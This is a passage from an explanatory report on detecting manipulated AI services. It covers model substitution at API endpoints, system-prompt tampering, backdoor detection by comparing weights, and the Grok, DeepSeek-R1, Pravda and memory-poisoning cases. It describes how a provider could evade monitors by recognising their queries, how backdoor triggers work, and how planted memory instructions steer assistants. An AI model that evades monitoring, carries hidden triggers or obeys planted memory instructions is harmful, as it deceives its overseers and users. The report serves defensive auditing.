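They then record 50 baseline responses to each of five such prompts, and later collect three more responses to each. Three responses to one prompt would not be enough, because if two tokens are still tied, the model will give the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time. On an expanded version of TinyChange, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while Model Equality Testing, adapted to the lowest temperature, reached 0.88 for $67 a year.

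The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. This time there was public evidence for one of them. Together AI's list of updates showed that the company had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to a completely different model.

### Changes to the system prompt

Altering a model's system prompt can change the views it expresses without changing its weights. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) look for such shifts by asking a model five general questions about politics or religion before and after a possible change. They convert each answer into a vector, average the vectors in each batch, and use a permutation test to judge whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain.

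In one experiment, the altered prompts instructed the model to believe a particular conspiracy theory but not to mention it, and the questions didn't mention it either. The test still detected at least 61 of 62 altered prompts on each of three models. It also detected 73 to 76 of 77 prompts that gave the model religious beliefs, and all 37 changes in an experiment with the real system prompt of xAI's Grok 4. Across all the experiments, it raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where the prompt hadn't changed.

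The unaltered cases used the same prompt both times, so the experiments don't show whether the test would flag a harmless edit, such as an instruction to give shorter answers. A company that ran the test daily at 5% significance would get about 18 false alarms a year by chance, so it would need a stricter threshold.

The monitor also has to query the product that people use. Improper changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025 affected the version on the social network X, and a company monitoring Grok through a separate service for developers might not have detected them.

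### Legitimate differences between services

Honest providers often run the same model with different settings, such as another temperature, a penalty on repeated words, or their own system prompt. A sensitive test will flag all of these, which makes it hard to tell whether a provider has replaced the model.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address this problem for models with published weights. They consider a provider that secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. The tester runs the claimed model privately and measures how surprising each of the service's responses is to it. Surprisal is the log probability with the sign reversed, added up over all the tokens in a response. Each response then gets the score

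z = (surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

If the tester expects a surprisal of 45 from the claimed model, with a standard deviation of 5, a response with a surprisal of 62 has a score of 3.4.

Legitimate settings tend to make all the responses a little more or less surprising, while another model produces a few that are much more surprising than the rest. The method therefore finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, which removes most of the overall shift, and then counts the responses that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers ran the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and chose a count that honest services would rarely exceed. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the test raises an alarm if more than 7 of 200 responses score above 3.

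In tests reported in October 2026, the test's false positive rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary endpoints that the researchers took to be honest. The researchers also simulated services that answered 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Model Equality Testing, with its threshold adjusted to tolerate the same legitimate configurations, detected none of the substitutions in the two settings where they compared the two methods directly.

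The test was worst at detecting when Qwen3.8-27B had been replaced with its previous version. With short answers, it detected the replacement 33% of the time when one provider supplied the older model. With long answers from the developer's own platform, it detected the replacement no more than 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older model.

The list of legitimate configurations also affects which endpoints get flagged. When Mei and colleagues left settings that discourage repetition off the list, the false positive rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%. Another endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. These alarms correctly indicated that the service was unusual, but they didn't show that it had substituted a model.

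A backdoored model might well pass this test, because few of its responses would stand out unless the trigger was present. Comparing average log probabilities is better for detecting backdoors because it can pick up a slight shift across all responses.

### Finding the cause of a change

Like a fall in accuracy, a change in a service's outputs doesn't prove an attack. The provider may have improved the model's safety, lowered its numerical precision to save money, or moved it to different hardware. Faults can also change outputs. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs that degraded the answers from Anthropic's Claude in 2025. The bugs affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

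Harmless changes also seem to be common. At the rate in the 189-endpoint study, a company monitoring 100 endpoints would get about 86 alarms a year. A lower p-value makes chance a less likely explanation for an alarm, but it doesn't distinguish an attack from a software update.

An outside user can check the provider's announcements and see whether the same model changed at other providers. If it changed at several providers at the same time, that suggests a common cause, such as a new version from the developer. A change at only one provider probably has a cause specific to that provider. The user can also ask the model about sensitive subjects or use the black-box methods described earlier to search for planted behaviour.

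The provider can investigate much more directly by comparing the digital fingerprint of the weights and the text of the system prompt with the approved versions, then checking who changed them and when. If both are unchanged, it can run the old and new software with the same weights to see whether the software caused the change. If the weights have changed, it can compare the two versions of the model.

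*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tests two ways of making that comparison, mainly on a Gemma model with 270 million weights. When a trigger phrase appears, the model with the planted backdoor writes code that sends web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

The first approach compares outputs, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did. A program gives the old and new versions of the model six ordinary coding tasks with their correct answers, and lists the tokens that are at least twice as likely in the new version at some point in an answer. None of the tasks contains the trigger, but for 45 of 47 fully fine-tuned models with the backdoor, the first token listed was "invalid", which had become more likely where the correct answer has "test". A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then compares the list with a short statement of what the update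 was supposed to change, and assesses whether the update does anything else that affects security. The second approach prepares a similar list from the weights alone.

| Models flagged | Comparing outputs | Comparing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, all weights adjusted | 46 of 47 | 40 of 47 |
| Backdoored, LoRA | 41 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Clean, all weights adjusted | 1 of 160 | 7 of 320 |
| Clean, LoRA | 1 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

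The success with LoRA shows that a backdoor's effects can be visible without the trigger if the tester chooses relevant inputs. All six tasks involved web addresses, which the backdoor was designed to change. Tasks on another subject might not have revealed it. Bulut also didn't test the method against attackers who knew about it.

The statement of the update's purpose was essential. When it said that the change of address was intended, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored models in the weight comparison. Investigators therefore need to know what the owner authorised as well as what changed.

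### When a service recognises the monitor

Monitoring works only if the service treats the monitor's requests like everyone else's. A request for one token in reply to "x", repeated every hour, is easy to recognise. Chauvin and colleagues warn that a provider could answer such requests consistently while giving other users a changed model, or reuse stored responses. They argue that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and, if discovered, would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

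A provider can also make monitoring harder without intending to hide anything. In September 2025, OpenAI set a minimum of 16 output tokens for requests made to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests. The minimum did not apply to OpenAI's own service.

A company can reduce the risk that its monitoring requests get special treatment by varying them, making them resemble its normal work, and sending them from its usual accounts. This costs more than sending a single-letter prompt, and the answers are harder to compare. The risk also depends on who made the change. A dishonest provider can exempt the monitor because it controls how its service handles every request, but an employee who can edit only the system prompt may be unable to do so.

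## How manipulations of real systems came to light

Three times in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok replied to users on the social network X while running with an altered system prompt. As Chauvin and colleagues note, xAI blamed employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. In the published accounts, no one credits a routine test with finding any of them, so any claim that a test run would have caught one sooner is an inference.

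### Grok's altered instructions

In February, an X user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print the instructions it was following. Grok's output included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation, eWeek reported. Models can invent instructions when asked for them, but xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed this one. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes Babuschkin as saying that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone to confirm it, and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. It is unclear how long the instruction had been in place.

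General accuracy tests would almost certainly have missed such a narrow change. Asking the model every day who spreads misinformation, and comparing its answers and cited sources with a baseline, would probably have revealed the change within a day or so.

The second change was much more obvious. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. X users noticed first, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

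xAI didn't comment until late the next day. It then said that the change had circumvented its review process for prompts, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports. CNBC Africa adds that xAI promised to publish its system prompts and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

A few ordinary questions sent to the live service every hour would probably have exposed this change before most users woke up. Tests built into the review process might never have run, because the change bypassed that process. Log probability tracking could also have detected it, but only if the tracking had covered the version of Grok on X.

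The third case was a faulty update, with no alleged intruder or rogue employee. According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally brought back a set of outdated instructions. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI says its staff noticed bad responses the next morning, but the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot.

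Staff looked for the cause using ablations, test runs that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the behaviour stops. These pointed to several lines in the prompt, including one that told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering.

To detect the effect of that line, a test before release would probably have needed to include threads with extremist posts, because a question sent on its own contains no hostile tone to copy. But Grok also produced Nazi references unprompted in some cases, so a large set of ordinary questions might have been enough.

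Musk put more emphasis on the underlying model. In a 12 July post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he said he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both explanations could be true, because an instruction can bring out something a model learned in training. Running the same instructions on a different model would help to distinguish the effects of the instructions from those of the model.

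Days later, the new Grok 4 also gave "MechaHitler" as its name, for yet another reason. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI explained that the model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral meme.

### Political words and insecure code

The security company CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant details about whom code was for affected how securely DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights, wrote it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes giving the model 50 programming tasks under 121 versions of the system prompt, which named different recipients for the code, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike ran each combination five times, producing 30,250 responses, and used another language model to judge how secure the code was. On 85 responses that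 a person had also scored, the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

When the prompt had no added words, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

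The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses. If the baseline also rests on 250, and all the responses are independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. Across 120 comparisons, chance would then produce three or four such gaps even if the words had no effect. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it corrected for this. The clustering of effects around subjects sensitive to the Chinese government is more persuasive than any single percentage.

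The refusals are harder to attribute to chance. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes DeepSeek-R1 planned the task in detail in its reasoning and then refused. CrowdStrike ran the published weights without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model itself.

A model can pick up conditional behaviour by accident, so none of this proves that DeepSeek planted a backdoor. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training to follow the Chinese government's political line may have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, which then affected its code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to settle the cause.

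The size of the effect also doesn't show whether it was accidental or deliberate. An accidental association might well produce a modest rise like this one, but some backdoors researchers deliberately planted also worked only a small share of the time. Better evidence would come from the training data, or from running the same tests on a version of the model from before any political training.

DeepSeek released the model in January 2025, and CrowdStrike published its findings ten months later. CrowdStrike's report includes no confirmation or explanation from DeepSeek. Testers could probably have found the pattern soon after release by giving the model the same tasks with and without politically sensitive names, but they would have needed many runs. Detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% with 80% power takes about 410 independent responses per condition. The testers would also have had to split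 the results by name.

### Chatbots and the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It launched in 2022, and a French government agency identified it in February 2024. A year later, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether the network's claims were reaching chatbots.

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports a test of ten chatbots on 15 false claims. Testers asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if it were true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation would. NewsGuard calls the third kind malign prompts, and some of them included instructions meant to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 34% of the 450 responses, debunked it in 48%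 and gave no real answer in 18%.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less repetition of false claims. In April 2025, they gave 13 prompts to four chatbots, running each prompt four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 responses supported a false claim. The study appeared in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*.

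Two later tests fall in between. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) applied NewsGuard's method to Anthropic's chatbot. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a joint experiment with NewsGuard that left out the malign prompts and added claims from China and Iran.

| Test | Questions | Chatbots | Responses | Result |
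|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | 15 claims; neutral, leading and malign | 10 | 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, five of them from NewsGuard | 4 | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | 10 pro-Russian claims; neutral, leading and malign | 1 | 30 | 17% repeated the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 claims; neutral and leading | 6 | 180 | About 25% failed to debunk the claim clearly |

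The choice of questions could explain much of the gap between the first two. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were malign, and its report doesn't say how many of the roughly 151 repeated claims came from them. Its examples include ten from ordinary questions, so the rate for those questions could be anywhere from about 3% to 50%.

The results also depend on how answers are scored. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a caution attached, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and not publishing the full set. NewsGuard wrote in Lawfare that its testers adopt realistic roles, such as a voter looking for information or a concerned parent.

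The two studies are much closer on how often chatbots cited the Pravda network, which happened in 12% of responses in NewsGuard's test and 8% in the other. They differ mainly on how the chatbots used the material. In the second study, only four of the 34 responses that cited Pravda sites used them to support a false claim.

All 34 of those responses came from NewsGuard's prompts or similarly narrow ones about details that only Pravda sites had covered, and none came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is mostly "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little reliable information, rather than successful poisoning of training data. But poisoned training data might also have the most influence on subjects that other sources ignore, so this pattern alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

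Dates provide better evidence of whether chatbots found Pravda articles through web search or training. One chatbot in NewsGuard's test cited a Pravda article from 20 February 2025, about two weeks before NewsGuard published its results. An article that recent almost certainly came from a web search. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 and began citing the network's social media posts instead, which also suggests it was searching the web. Yet Alyukov and colleagues found that Copilot still produced nearly all the Pravda citations in April, so any block was incomplete.

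Neither study asked each question twice, with web search on and off, which would probably have shown how much of the problem came from retrieval. NPR did put the same questions to ordinary search engines. The chatbots failed less often than the first page of search results did, which suggests that much of the trouble lies in what is available online. None of these reports includes confirmation from a company that the network had affected a model's training.

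Repeated audits can show whether the problem is growing if they include enough questions. Marchl and colleagues describe Claude as increasingly vulnerable because it repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 3 of 20 responses to typical users. With so few responses, the true rate for similar questions could plausibly be between 3% and 38%.

### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Some assistants save facts about a user and use them in later conversations. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes companies that exploit this through website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The button opens the user's own assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source.

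Microsoft's researchers found 50 such requests from 31 companies over 60 days. All came from real businesses promoting themselves, including one security vendor. The researchers examined links in email traffic and did not test assistants' answers, so they could confirm the attempts but not how many succeeded. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer work on its Copilot.

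A provider's routine tests would probably miss a planted memory, because it exists only in one user's account. The user could ask for the same recommendation with memory on and then off, and see whether the favoured company disappears. Reading the list of saved memories, which Microsoft recommends, is quicker.

### The cases nobody reports

Claims that someone has poisoned a model's training data can be harder to confirm. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in its AI incidents monitor, describes a covert trade in feeding false data and backdoors into large models. The summary is AI-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official view, so it is a reason to investigate rather than a confirmed case. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* mentions malware found in May 2026 in a popular model repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing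 models. Malware attacks the computer that opens the files and need not change the model's behaviour.

The company also looked for figures on how common data poisoning is and found none. Counting reported cases wouldn't show how common it is, because the count would miss attacks that stay hidden. People noticed the May change to Grok within hours because the chatbot talked about South Africa to baseball fans. A backdoor with a rare trigger might affect only a few people, who could easily take its effects for an ordinary mistake. So the short delays in the Grok cases don't show that people usually discover manipulation quickly.

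Outsiders often depend on the operator to explain why a system misbehaved, even when everyone agrees that it did. Users could see what Grok wrote, but only xAI had the records of who changed the prompt. In its explanations, xAI blamed individual employees for two failures that its own review process should have prevented.
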